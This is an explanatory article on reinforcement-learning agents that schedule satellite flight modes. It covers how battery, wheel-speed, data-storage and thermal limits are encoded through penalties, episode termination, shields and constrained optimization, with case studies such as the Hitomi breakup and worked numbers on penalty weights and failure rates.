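# Keeping reinforcement-learning spacecraft within resource limits: penalties, terminal failures, shields and constrained optimization

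## How does a reinforcement-learning agent operate a spacecraft?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. Since about 2019, engineers have used the method to decide when a satellite should photograph the ground, send the images to Earth, or stop and recharge. In *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 203 papers on its use in spaceflight, from docking to planetary landing, and found that most of the evidence still comes from simulation.

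Learning to operate a satellite by trial and error is difficult because mistakes can end the mission. The battery can run flat, the data store can fill, the electronics can overheat, and the wheels that turn the satellite can reach their top speed. A reward for pictures alone doesn't account for these limits, so designers have to add them. They can do so at four main points in the loop between agent and spacecraft.

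### One satellite, one decision at a time

Herrmann and Schaub (2023), in *A comparative analysis of reinforcement learning algorithms for earth-observing satellite scheduling*, simulated a satellite in low Earth orbit that photographs 135 targets on the ground and sends the pictures down to ground stations. Solar panels charge its battery. Motor-driven flywheels, called reaction wheels, turn the satellite. When a wheel spins up one way, the satellite rotates the other way.

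At each decision the agent reads a list of numbers: the satellite's position and velocity, which way it points and how fast it is rotating, the wheel speeds, the battery charge and data store as fractions of full, and how much data went down to the ground since the last decision. The list also gives the location and priority of the next three targets, and a 1 or a 0 for whether the satellite is in Earth's shadow. The agent answers with one of six flight modes. A flight mode is a high-level action that ordinary flight software carries out:

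- Charge. The software switches off the camera and transmitter and turns the solar panels towards the Sun.
- Desaturate. The panels face the Sun and thrusters fire to take stored momentum out of the wheels.
- Downlink. The transmitter comes on and sends stored pictures whenever a ground station is in view.
- Image, with a separate mode for each of the next three targets. The software points the camera and takes the picture once the aim is good enough.

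The agent picks a mode and never drives a wheel or thruster itself. Picking a mode doesn't guarantee its result. Stephenson and Schaub (2024) point out in *BSK-RL* that the charging mode achieves nothing while the satellite is in Earth's shadow. The solar panels also gather power in any other mode, as long as sunlight falls on them.

Herrmann, Stephenson and Schaub wrote these papers at the Autonomous Vehicle Systems (AVS) Lab of the University of Colorado Boulder. *Getting Started*, the lab's tutorial for its software, logs a simpler satellite over one 95-minute orbit. This satellite can only scan the ground below for a minute or charge for ten minutes. A fixed script chooses between these two modes, with no learning involved.

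The battery starts at about 17%. The first minute of scanning earns nothing, because the satellite is still turning to face the ground. The second minute earns 24 points, one for each second of imaging, and the third earns the full 60. Meanwhile, the data store climbs from 59.6% to 68.0% full. The script then switches to charging for the rest of the orbit, and all ten charging steps earn 0. The satellite soon passes into shadow, where the battery falls from 33.2% to 32.4% over half an hour despite the charging mode. Once the satellite is back in sunlight, the battery reaches 100% in about 36 minutes.

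### The vocabulary

Researchers call a problem of this shape a Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts:

- The state is everything about the satellite and its surroundings that bears on what happens next.
- The action is the flight mode.
- The transition rule gives the next state once the agent has acted; here it is the physics of the satellite.
- The reward is the number that comes back.
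- The discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the satellite got there. In practice the agent sees only part of the state (the list of numbers above), so the problem is more precisely a partially observable MDP.

A policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to its next action. In all these experiments it is a neural network, and a small one by current standards. An episode is one complete run, from a starting state until the simulation stops. The return is the total discounted reward over an episode:

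$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor lies between 0 and 1. In *Improving Robustness of Autonomous Spacecraft Scheduling Using Curriculum Learning*, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub set it to 0.999 for a satellite that picks a mode every three minutes. At that setting, a reward three orbits away counts for about 91% of its value, and a reward two days away counts for a little over a third.

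The last term is value: the return that the agent can expect from a given state onwards if it follows its policy. Value lets a choice made now carry the weight of its consequences. For the best possible policy, and with a transition rule that leaves nothing to chance, the value of a state s is

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \right]$$

where R is the immediate reward for action a and s′ is the state that follows.

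### Why would the agent ever charge?

In Herrmann and Schaub's reward function, the agent receives a small reward when the satellite takes a picture and ten times as much when the picture first reaches the ground, with more for important targets. It receives −1 for emptying the battery, overfilling the data store or overspeeding the wheels. Everything else earns 0, including a perfectly timed charge. In *Learning Policies for Autonomous Earth-Observing Satellite Scheduling over Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, Stephenson, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub (2025) also gave charging no reward or penalty of its own for a satellite with a power limit. The agent only misses the rewards for pictures that the satellite could have taken while charging.

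Looking one step ahead, then, charging always loses to a picture. The case for it sits in the second term of the value equation. Suppose the satellite could earn r by imaging now. Charging is the better choice only if

$$\gamma \left[ V(\text{after charging}) - V(\text{after imaging}) \right] > r$$

Charging the battery is the better choice only if it adds more future reward than the agent would earn by taking images now. In the tutorial, ten minutes of settled scanning earns 600 points, so a ten-minute charge has to add more than 600 points of future reward.

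The agent's incentive to keep its battery charged therefore depends entirely on how much less future reward it expects with an empty one. If an empty battery had no effect in the simulation beyond a zero on a gauge, the two expected rewards would be equal and the agent would have no reason to charge. Designers decide the consequences of an empty battery, and the agent has to learn them from experience, which usually means draining the battery in many simulated runs.

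In Stephenson and Schaub's demonstration, an agent learns to operate a satellite with four modes: scan, downlink, desaturate and charge. It earns up to 1.0 for scanning continuously over five orbits, and loses 1.0 if the satellite runs out of power, which also ends the episode. Over 50 million training decisions, the agent quickly learned to survive, then cut surplus charging to make room for scanning. It began to manage downlink well only after about 17 million decisions, so that fewer episodes ended with a full data store. By the end of training, the satellite survived 94.5% of episodes. Some of the remaining failures were unavoidable, such as when the satellite began in shadow with little charge, but Stephenson and Schaub do not say how many.

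### How training changes the policy

Most of these experiments train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), or with a close variant. PPO alternates between running the current policy in the simulator to collect data and using that data to update the network. For each decision, it estimates an advantage, which is how much better or worse the outcome was than the agent's value estimate. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

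A large update can ruin a working policy, so PPO limits the benefit of large changes by clipping its objective. It divides the new probability of an action by the old one, and once that ratio moves more than a set fraction from 1 in the favourable direction, the objective stops improving. Stephenson and colleagues set the fraction to 0.2. If the old policy charged 10% of the time in some situation and charging turned out well, raising that figure past 12% in one round of updates would not improve the objective further. The next round can start from the new level. Herrmann and Schaub compared PPO with several other learning methods on two satellite problems and found that PPO and a shielded version of it were the most stable, reaching good policies quickly across training runs.

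### Why training happens in a simulator

Learning by trial and error takes many attempts. Stephenson and colleagues trained each policy for 24 hours on 32 processor cores, and in that time the agent completed 20,000 to 25,000 simulated episodes of three orbits each, equivalent to 11 to 14 years of satellite operations. Training on a real satellite would take that many years, and the satellite would not survive the early ones, because an untrained policy picks modes more or less at random. A simulator can be reset after each failure.

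The simulator is Basilisk, an open-source program from the AVS Lab and the university's Laboratory for Atmospheric and Space Physics (LASP). It simulates the satellite's rotation and wheels, drag from the upper atmosphere, sunlight on the panels, and the contents of the battery and data store. Fairly complex set-ups run at about 500 to 1,000 times real time. BSK-RL, the lab's reinforcement-learning package, wraps Basilisk in a standard interface. The learning algorithm sends a flight mode to the package, which runs the simulation forward and returns the new observation, the reward and two flags.

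One flag marks termination, where the episode ends and no future value remains, and the other marks truncation, where the simulation stops but the agent may still count the value that would have followed. BSK-RL checks at every step whether the satellite is within limits such as battery charge, wheel speed and altitude. If it is not, the episode terminates, and the designer can also have BSK-RL subtract a penalty.

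The agent can interact with the simulated satellite only through its flight software, as it would in orbit, which is a good reason to take the results seriously. But most of the experiments on resource limits come from the lab that builds the simulator, so an error in the shared models could affect all of them without anyone noticing.

Training episodes usually last three to five orbits, whereas missions last months or years. Episodes are kept short mostly because computing time is limited. The same amount of simulated time can cover a few long missions or thousands of short ones with different starting points, and the agent learns more from the varied short ones. In Stephenson and Schaub's demonstration, each episode starts with the battery anywhere from 30% to 100% full, the data store up to 80% full, and each wheel at a random speed up to half its maximum.

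Truncation is meant to help an agent trained on short episodes account for a longer mission. When a three-orbit episode stops on schedule, the algorithm adds its estimate of the value still to come, as if the mission went on. The agent's training experience limits how good this estimate can be, and a slow build-up of wheel momentum that is harmless over three orbits may not be harmless over thirty. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub trained some of their policies on episodes of 90 decisions, just under three orbits, and then ran them for 11,250 decisions, or 355 orbits. The longer run still covers only 23 days of flight. *Improving Robustness of Autonomous Earth-Observing Spacecraft Using Training Environment Enhancements*, a later article on the same problem, reports that policies often do not carry over well to longer missions.

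### Onboard agents and ground schedulers

Traditionally, people or optimization programs on the ground work out a schedule and upload it, and the satellite follows it step by step. If a picture fails or a more urgent request comes in, someone has to make a new plan. Some spacecraft were planning onboard before reinforcement learning was used for this. NASA's Deep Space One carried a planner called Remote Agent in the 1990s, and the Earth-Observing 1 satellite later repaired its own plans in orbit. A trained policy uses the current numbers to pick the next mode, without making a plan.

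Stephenson and colleagues report that their agents take about 10 milliseconds per decision, while a standard solver takes hours to schedule 10,000 picture requests over ten orbits. When many requests covered the globe evenly, the agents collected more than the best plan the solver found in an hour, and about 80% of the upper bound the solver could prove. When requests clustered around cities, the best agents collected 77% as much as the solver's plan. Neither comparison included a power limit, which is what this kind of solver has the most trouble with, because it can only approximate how a battery charges and drains, while the agent learns from the full simulation.

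Reinforcement learning can also run on the ground. *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling on NASA’s Carruthers Geocorona Observatory* (Zhang, Craig and Waldrop, 2026) describes a learned scheduler that builds long plans in advance, which staff can inspect before the spacecraft acts on them. Nobody reviews an onboard agent's decisions before the satellite carries them out, so whatever keeps the satellite within its limits has to be part of the policy or run alongside it onboard.

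### Where the four encodings act

Designers can put a limit into the loop at four points:

- A penalty acts in the reward: the agent loses points when the satellite breaks a limit, or in some designs when it comes close to one.
- A terminal failure acts in the episode's end: the simulation stops at the broken limit, and the agent forfeits every reward that would have followed.
- A shield acts between policy and spacecraft: a separate component checks each mode the policy picks and substitutes a safe one when it judges the choice unsafe.
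- A constrained formulation acts in the optimization problem: training looks for the highest return among policies whose expected cost, such as the probability of failure, stays under a stated bound.

Lu and colleagues classify safety mechanisms in much the same way, by where each one intervenes. They do not list terminal failure separately, and they add action masking, which is similar to a shield and removes forbidden modes before the policy chooses.

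Designers often combine these methods of enforcing resource limits. Stephenson and Schaub's demonstration pairs a penalty with a terminal failure. Stephenson and colleagues allow for both in their power-limited satellite and add a shield that orders charging when the battery runs low. Penalties, terminal failures and constrained formulations shape the policy during training, and after launch they affect its behavior only through what the network learned. A shield can also run on the satellite and keep checking the policy's actions during flight.

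## What do operators want from each resource limit?

Operators want different things from different resource limits. An empty battery can end a mission, while a full data store usually means losing a few pictures. To judge whether a penalty or a shield works, we need to know how each resource runs out, how bad the result is, and whether anyone can undo it.

### How each resource runs out

The battery gains whatever the satellite generates and loses whatever it uses. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A physics-constrained deep reinforcement learning method for autonomous mission planning*, wrote this balance for a probe orbiting Titan, Saturn's largest moon:

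$$E(t+\Delta t) = E(t) + \frac{(P_{\text{gen}} - P_{\text{base}})\,\Delta t}{3600} - e(a)$$

Here E is the stored energy in watt-hours, P_gen is the power generated, and P_base is the power that the basic systems draw, both in watts. Each step lasts Δt seconds, and e(a) is the extra energy that action a uses. The Titan probe has a nuclear power source that works day and night. On a solar-powered satellite, P_gen depends on the angle between the panels and the Sun, and drops to zero in shadow.

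Nagano and Schaub, in *Enhancing Fault Resilience in RL-Based Satellite Autonomous Task Scheduling*, simulate a satellite with a 160 watt-hour battery whose basic systems draw 20 watts. Without sunlight, a full battery would last eight hours, or about five orbits, and less when the camera and wheels also draw power. When the battery is empty, the radio, computer and attitude control all stop. The satellite may restart if sunlight later falls on its panels, but operators can't count on that.

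The data store fills when the camera works and empties only when the transmitter can reach a ground station. Once it is full, new pictures are either lost or overwrite old ones. The next downlink makes room again, with no lasting harm to the store, but the missed pictures may be worth less if taken later. Li and colleagues, for example, include targets that appear during the mission and lose value exponentially from then on. A deep-space probe can also wait a long time to transmit. Li and colleagues' probe transmits only in an allotted contact window, when neither Titan nor Saturn blocks the line to Earth, and its data rate falls with the square of the distance.

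Reaction wheels store angular momentum. Turning the satellite only trades momentum between its body and its wheels, but torques from outside add to the total. They come from sources such as atmospheric drag and the slightly stronger pull of gravity on the satellite's near end. If nothing removes momentum, the total after time t is

$$H(t) = H(0) + \int_0^t \tau_{\text{ext}}\, dt$$

where τ_ext is the outside torque. Nagano and Schaub set it to 0.0001 newton-metres. Pushing steadily in one direction, that torque would add 0.57 newton-metre-seconds in a 95-minute orbit, and the same again in the next.

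A wheel at top speed can't absorb any more momentum in that direction, and the satellite loses control of its attitude. Its solar panels may then turn away from the Sun and stop charging the battery. Before that point, the satellite can unload the momentum by firing thrusters or using magnetic torquers, which are electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field.

A component's temperature depends on where the satellite points and what it is running, because both sunlight and the electronics supply heat. Heavy parts warm slowly, so a satellite can often hold an attitude that would eventually overheat them, as long as it turns away in time. The temperature limit then effectively restricts how long the satellite can stay in that attitude. Briefly exceeding the limit may only force a component to shut down, but exceeding it for long can cause permanent damage.

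### Margins, flight rules and safe mode

Operators try to stay well away from these limits, and the room they leave is called a margin. Engineers build some of this margin into the design. For power, the margin is the share of available power that the spacecraft is not expected to use, calculated for the end of the mission, when the hardware has aged. NASA Goddard's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) require a power margin of more than 25% in the earliest studies, falling in steps to more than 5% during assembly and testing. The margin can shrink as the design settles because fewer surprises remain.

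Operating margins serve the same purpose after launch. Herrmann and Schaub set the shield's warning levels in their harder scheduling problem at 25% battery charge, 60% of maximum wheel speed and a data store 95% full. The margins are wider for the battery and wheels, which can end the mission if they reach their limits, than for the data store. In their simpler problem, with a slightly different satellite, the levels are 20% for the battery and 80% for the wheels. They tuned these levels by hand, so they suit those simulated satellites and not spacecraft in general.

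Operators turn a margin into an instruction by writing a flight rule, which sets in advance a limit on what they may command or allow. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) covers power margins and operation within flight rules in separate chapters of its design principles.

A learned policy also has margins, but they are implicit. *Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025), a paper on running small satellites with reinforcement learning, looks for them in plots of wheel saturation against battery charge. If the agent doesn't act early enough when the charge is low, the paper suggests widening the margin by changing the simulated battery's capacity or power draw so that more training runs end in failure.

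When something goes wrong anyway, most spacecraft fall back on safe mode. Pujari (2018), in *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, describes a spacecraft in this mode as having its non-essential equipment off and holding an attitude in which it generates more power than it uses, keeps its temperature stable and can receive commands. NASA Goddard adds that the fault that triggered safe mode should not be able to compromise the mode itself, which should rely on as little hardware as possible.

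Safe mode protects the spacecraft but stops science until people on the ground have found the problem. Scientific American reported that the Hubble Space Telescope had been in safe mode since 24 May 2024. Engineers planned to resume observations around mid-June, about three weeks later, according to Spaceflight Now's *Despite gyro failure NASA says Hubble Space Telescope still up to world* (2024). Astronomers can't simply move the missed observations to the following week, since they book space telescopes months in advance, as Popular Science's *How ‘safe mode’ protects space telescopes like Hubble and TESS* points out.

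Such interruptions are a normal part of spaceflight. Pujari analysed a database of 240 safe-mode events on 21 interplanetary spacecraft, an average of 11 per spacecraft. Planners use records like these to decide how much spare time a mission needs, especially if its low-thrust electric engines must run for weeks or months at a stretch.

A satellite that stopped for three weeks once a year would lose about 6% of its observing time. On those numbers alone, an operator might prefer the occasional safe mode to a cautious policy that takes 10% fewer pictures on every orbit.

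The Boulder simulations have no such middle outcome. A simulated satellite operates normally at 1% charge and fails permanently at 0%, whereas a real one would normally have gone into safe mode well before then. A "failure" in these experiments could therefore correspond to a lost satellite or to three lost weeks, and operators would weigh those very differently.

### The loss of Hitomi

Safe mode is only a cheap way out if it works. Japan's X-ray observatory Hitomi broke up on 26 March 2016, 38 days after launch, when its safe mode made a manageable problem fatal. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), from the Japanese space agency, reconstructs the sequence from telemetry and simulations:

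1. At about 03:22 Japanese time, Hitomi finished turning towards a new target. Its star tracker, a camera that works out the satellite's attitude from the stars, dropped out at a bad moment. This left the control software with a large error in its gyroscope correction, and it calculated that the motionless satellite was rotating at 21.7 degrees per hour.
2. The wheels acted to stop this imaginary rotation and so started a real one. The star tracker came back with the correct attitude, but the software rejected any reading more than 1 degree away from its own estimate.
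3. Hitomi's magnetic torquers could not unload the wheels properly with the wrong attitude. By the last contact, at about 10:00, the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds of momentum, against a limit of 120.
4. A few minutes later the momentum passed the limit, and Hitomi switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. This should have turned the panels to the Sun and left the satellite spinning slowly. But the thruster settings were wrong, and the thrusters spun it faster and faster.
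5. At about 10:37 the solar panels broke off. JAXA's structural analysis puts their breaking point at 150 degrees per second, roughly 25,000 times the original drift.

The attitude error caused momentum to build up in Hitomi's wheels, and the incorrect thruster settings then caused the satellite to break up. With correct settings, Hitomi would probably have lost only some observing time when its wheels reached their limit. A spacecraft can recover from saturated wheels only while the system that unloads them works.

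This matters for the learning experiments because their desaturate mode relies on working thrusters. If a policy or shield on Hitomi had ordered thruster desaturation at 60% of the limit, the spacecraft would probably have used the same faulty settings, only sooner.

The settings had been on board for four weeks. An operator at a support company did not know that some negative numbers had to be changed to positive ones by hand when moving them between two programs. Nobody ran the new settings through the simulator before the upload. NASA Goddard's rules call for this kind of check, an end-to-end test to confirm that a control loop pushes in the right direction.

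JAXA also found that the design favoured observing time over safety. A separate sensor could have shown that the panels were turning away from the Sun. The designers left it out of the safe-mode decision because its reliable field of view was narrower than the range of normal pointing, so it might have triggered safe mode needlessly. The project had detailed requirements for good observing conditions but few for safety and reliability.

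A needless safe mode usually does far less harm than a missed one. On 10 October 2018, three seconds of bad gyroscope data gave the computer on NASA's Chandra X-ray Observatory a false momentum value, which triggered safe mode. The telescope was back in its normal pointing mode within five days, according to a NASA update quoted in *Chandra Goes In And Out Of Safe Mode* (Cowing, 2018). Hitomi's designers avoided this sort of false alarm but lost a mission planned to last three years.

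### The same resource, encoded differently

Researchers do not agree on what should happen in a simulation when a resource limit is broken. Herrmann and Schaub treat an overfull data store as a failure, like an empty battery. In *Performance Evaluation of Shielded Neural Networks for Autonomous Agile Earth Observing Satellites*, by Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub, a full store only prevents the satellite from taking new pictures. Their agent earns no reward for downlinking and does so only to free up storage. Nagano and Schaub leave data storage out.

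| Study | Battery | Wheels | Data store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herrmann and Schaub, harder problem | Empty is a failure | Overspeed is a failure | Overfull is a failure |
| Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub | Empty ends the episode | Overspeed ends the episode | Full blocks new pictures |
| Nagano and Schaub | Empty ends the episode | Overspeed ends the episode | Not modelled |
| Li and colleagues | Planner rules out actions that would cut into a safety margin | Not modelled | Planner rules out actions that would cut into a safety margin |

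How a full data store is treated changes what the agent learns. If overfilling it is treated as seriously as losing the satellite, the agent should give up a lot of imaging to avoid it. Few operators would want that unless an overflow could corrupt the data already on board. Blocking new pictures is closer to the real effect of a full store. Failure rates are also hard to compare between papers, since one may count a full store as a failure and another may not.

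None of these four studies models temperature, and other learning research rarely does. The only resource in *Learning-Based Planning for Improving Science Return of Earth Observation Satellites* (2025) is battery charge, which the agent weighs against the clouds in view. Lu and colleagues list thermal budgets as a potential use of constrained formulations, but not among the applications they found. Li and colleagues forbid the Titan probe to point its camera too close to the Sun, but that rule depends only on the current angle, not on how long the camera has been warming up.

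One exception is *ASTREA* (2025), in which an agent manages the load on a satellite's processor to keep it from overheating. The agent observes a "danger ratio", the share of temperature sensors within 10% of their limit, and earns a bonus for staying thermally safe. But it controls heat through computing rather than pointing, so it doesn't show how an agent would handle a limit on time in a hot attitude. To learn such a limit, an agent would need to observe the temperature or the time already spent in that attitude. Otherwise, two situations that look identical to the agent could require different actions.

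### Three things a limit can mean

An operator who sets a limit may have one of three intentions:

- **Never cross.** No run may break the limit, whatever the reward. The probability of a violation has to be zero.
- **Cross rarely, within a stated risk.** The probability of breaking the limit during the mission has to stay below a number δ that the operator chooses, such as 1%.
- **Avoid when cheap.** Each violation has a price, and the policy should maximize return minus the total price. A valuable enough picture justifies breaking the limit.

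Operators usually need to avoid filling the data store only when doing so sacrifices little mission value. They want the battery never to empty and a wheel never to overspeed, or they accept only a very small probability δ of either. How strict a temperature limit should be depends on the component and on how far and how long it overheats. Operators may also want two limits on the same resource. For example, they may let the battery dip below a 25% margin for a rare opportunity but refuse any risk of emptying it.

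Ensuring that a spacecraft never crosses a limit is hard, even when designers intend it. Li and colleagues' planner predicts stored energy and data one step ahead and removes every action that would cut into the safety margins. If no action passes, it still lets the probe idle, because the probe has to do something. So the rule holds only as long as the probe never reaches a state where every action fails the check.

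A stated risk needs equally careful wording because, as Lu and colleagues point out, a bound on expected cost does not rule out violations in individual runs. Suppose the limit is an average of one violation per run. A policy with one violation in each of 100 runs meets it, and so does a policy with 99 clean runs and one run with 100 violations. If each violation is a minute of overheating, the second policy may destroy the satellite in one of every 100 missions. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting violations for each run and, where relevant, a measure of the worst outcomes, such as the average cost of the worst 5% of runs.

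### Measuring what a policy achieves

Five measures help to show which intention a policy meets:

- **Violation rate** is the share of decisions, or of time, that the satellite spends outside a limit. It suits margins and limits that do no lasting harm.
- **Failure rate** is the share of runs that end in failure, or the number of failures per orbit flown.
- **Survival over time** is the share of satellites still working after a given number of orbits.
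- **Return per orbit while alive** is the reward collected divided by the number of orbits before failure.
- **Cumulative return** is all the reward collected by the end of the test. A dead satellite adds nothing to it.

These measures can rank the same policies in opposite orders. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub trained a policy on three-orbit episodes and tested it over 90 orbits. At the end of the test, 49.8% of the satellites were still alive without a shield, compared with at least 99.67% with any of four shields. When the targets clustered around cities, the unshielded satellites earned the most reward per orbit while alive but the least in total.

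A cumulative return means little without the length of the test. If the risk of failure is the same on every orbit, 49.8% survival over 90 orbits means a risk of about 0.77% per orbit. The average satellite then works for about 65 of the 90 orbits, and it would have to earn 38% more per orbit to match one that never fails. Over a five-year mission of about 27,700 orbits, it would last 130 orbits on average, or less than nine days, and would have to earn more than 200 times as much per orbit.

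Short tests can also make a dangerous policy look safe. Nagano and Schaub report "aliveness", the share of satellites that complete three orbits without emptying the battery or overspeeding a wheel. A policy with a 0.77% risk of failure per orbit would score nearly 98%.

Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub also compared only the satellites that survived all 90 orbits, and found that the shielded and unshielded ones earned about the same reward. They take this as evidence that shields reduce reward only slightly. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the half of the unshielded runs that survived may have had easier conditions.

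Testing alone can hardly show that failures will never happen. Every satellite survived with one of the shields, and the reported percentages are consistent with about 600 runs per shield. Even with no failures in 600 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.5% per 90 orbits, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 78% of satellites would fail within five years.

Showing that the risk of failure over five years is below 1% would take about 8 million simulated orbits without a failure, or 1,500 years of flight. Simulating them at the pace of Stephenson and colleagues' training runs would take about four months of computing.

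## What does an agent learn when breaking a limit only costs reward?

The simplest way to tell an agent about a limit is to subtract points whenever the satellite breaks it and let the episode carry on. At every step the agent then receives

$$r - w\,c(s)$$

where r is the mission reward, c(s) measures the breach in state s, and w is a weight that the designer chooses. In the most basic version, c is 1 while the satellite is outside the limit and 0 otherwise.

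### The weight is a price

Suppose a picture adds 0.5 to the reward and each step with the battery below 20% subtracts 0.1. If the satellite can get one extra picture by spending four steps below 20%, its total reward rises by 0.1. Five steps would leave the total unchanged, and six would lower it. Leaving discounting aside, a well-trained agent will spend up to four steps below the limit for each extra picture. This isn't a training failure, because the agent is maximizing the reward the designer chose.

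More generally, a breach that lasts k steps and brings n extra pictures worth v each pays off whenever

$$n v > w k$$

The right weight therefore depends on the value of the pictures and the density of targets, as well as on the battery. If each picture becomes worth 1.0, the agent will accept nine steps below the limit instead of four. At the original value, it will accept a ten-step dip, with a penalty of 1.0, for three extra targets in a cluster of cities but not for one in the ocean. A designer who tuned w on evenly spread targets could see new breaches once customers asked for more pictures of cities.

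In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a Titan probe loses points for using resources, whether or not it is near a limit. A picture earns 30 points for a routine target and up to 90 for a short-lived one. Excluding any turning, each picture uses about 8.3 of the probe's 2,000 watt-hours and a twentieth of its data storage. With weights of 100 for energy and 25 for storage, the penalties are about 0.4 and 1.25 points, which together are 2% to 6% of what the picture earns.

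They then changed parts of the reward by 20%, retrained the policy each time, and tested every version on the same 20 ten-day scenarios:

| Change to the reward | Daily reward, scored at the original weights | Targets completed | Average peak storage | Lowest energy margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,324.5 | 60.7% | 86% | 246 Wh |
| Pictures worth 20% more | 1,336.2 | 61.7% | 92% | 224 Wh |
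| Energy and storage charges 20% lower | 1,331.4 | 61.3% | 93% | 210 Wh |
| Energy and storage charges 20% higher | 1,297.6 | 59.5% | 80% | 304 Wh |
| Downlink worth 20% more | 1,316.8 | 59.8% | 77% | 244 Wh |

Raising the reward for pictures ran down the probe's reserves almost as much as lowering the penalty for using resources, as the inequality predicts. The probe's planner still masked actions that would cut into its safety margin, here 200 watt-hours, so the table shows how close each policy came to the limits but not how often it would have broken them without the mask.

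Li and colleagues trained only one policy per setting, so the small differences in reward may not be reliable. Two of the altered policies scored higher than the original one on the original weights. That couldn't happen if training had found the best policy for those weights and the test had scored policies the same way training did. Part of the gap may arise because training discounts later rewards and the test doesn't, and the rest may be due to chance.

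### Why not set a very high price?

If the agent could foresee every breach, a huge weight would do no harm, because the agent would never have to pay it. But spacecraft are uncertain. Suppose the battery is at 25%, and a picture worth 0.5 carries a 2% risk of ten steps below 20%, because the turn may use more power than expected. The expected charge is

$$0.02 \times 10 \times w = 0.2w$$

At w = 0.1 this comes to 0.02, and the agent should take the picture. Once w passes 2.5, it should refuse. At w = 100 it should refuse even if the risk is just above 1 in 2,000. As w rises, the satellite spends more of its time charging to avoid smaller risks.

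Training can make this worse, because the agent's early, nearly random attempts at imaging often break a limit. If the penalty weight is large, the agent may learn to stop imaging before it learns when to charge, and it then has little chance to learn how to take pictures safely.

Li and colleagues try to prevent this kind of caution with a small penalty for idling, 0.05 points a minute. Over an idle day that adds up to 72 points, against a typical daily reward of about 1,300. Changing the penalty by 20% made little difference, so it probably only discourages idling when acting risks little reward.

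### Flat and rising penalties

A flat penalty is the same at 19% charge as at 1%, so once the battery is below the limit, the penalty gives the agent no reason to stay near it. Above the limit the penalty is zero, so the agent has no reason to keep a reserve unless uncertainty makes a breach likely.

Designers can instead start charging at a warning level and raise the price as the battery approaches its limit:

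$$c(b) = \left(\frac{b_{\text{warn}} - b}{b_{\text{warn}} - b_{\text{min}}}\right)^2 \quad \text{for } b < b_{\text{warn}}$$

Here b is the battery charge. With a warning level of 40% and a limit of 20%, the penalty is 0.06 at 35% charge, 0.25 at 30% and 1 at 20%. The agent loses almost no reward by dipping slightly below the warning level, but each further percentage point adds more to the penalty than the last.

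The best comparison of a flat penalty with one that rises near the limit comes from robotics. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars. The arm could pass through a pillar, losing 0.2 points for each step inside it. It also lost 0.05 points for every step it took, so detours reduced its reward. With the flat penalty alone, the arm learned to pass an average of 9.6 mm from the nearest pillar. Adding a penalty that began 80 mm from the pillar and rose towards its surface increased the average distance to 47.9 mm.

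Making the flat penalty larger worked less well than using the rising one. At 25 times its original size, the flat penalty left the gap at 9.9 mm, and at 50 times it widened the gap only to 17.3 mm, with large differences between training runs. Hao then tested the policies on pillars with a radius of 55 mm instead of 30 mm. The arm reached its goal without a collision in 89.4% of attempts when trained with the rising penalty, and in 18.0% when trained with the largest flat one.

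Keeping that reserve made the arm's path about 19% longer, and at the end of training the arm reached the goal slightly less often than with the flat penalty (93.5% against 99.0%). A satellite that kept a similar reserve would spend more time charging and take fewer pictures. A thicker pillar might correspond to an old battery that drains faster than the simulated one. The comparison isn't exact, because Hao's arm couldn't sense the pillars while a satellite can measure its battery, but the advantage persisted when Hao let the arm observe the pillars.

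Engineers have used both kinds of penalty on satellites, mostly in controllers that drive the wheels directly instead of choosing flight modes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025) applies a flat penalty of −1 for every step in which the satellite rotates faster than 0.1 radians per second about any axis. Each step on target adds 1 to the reward, so rotating too fast for one step is worthwhile only if it brings the satellite onto its target at least one step sooner. The reward also includes a penalty that grows with the torque applied, but the designers still limited torque to half the wheels' maximum to reduce the risk of saturating them.

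*LeLaR* (2025) describes a learned attitude controller demonstrated in orbit. The reward for controlling its magnetic torquers falls as the wheel speeds move further from their target and as torquer effort increases. The controller therefore learns to unload momentum gradually, long before a wheel reaches its top speed.

### Several limits need several weights

With more than one limit, the reward becomes

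$$r - w_1 c_1(s) - w_2 c_2(s) - w_3 c_3(s)$$

and the weights also set exchange rates between the limits. If a step with a low battery costs 0.1 and a step with a nearly full data store costs 0.05, the agent will accept up to two steps of full storage to avoid one of low battery. Such choices come up often, because emptying the store takes power. A designer who raises the storage weight to stop overflows may find that the satellite now transmits when it should be charging.

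The scale of each reward term matters too. *LeLaR* trained the wheels and the magnetic torquers with separate rewards, then combined the two rewards for a final round of training. It first had to divide the wheel reward by 11 to keep it from dominating the torquer reward.

Finding good weights by trial and error is slow. Testing every combination of five values for each of three limits means training 125 policies. Stephenson and colleagues used 24 hours per policy, and at that rate the training would take four months on one 32-core machine. A change in the mission could then make the results out of date.

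One way around this is to train a single policy with many different reward coefficients. The Boulder lab's BSK-RL package can now multiply the level of a satellite resource by a coefficient and add the result to the reward, according to AVS Lab's *Release Notes*. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of bsk_rl* adds that designers can vary this coefficient between episodes and include it in the agent's observations. Operators could then change the coefficient after training, within the range used in training.

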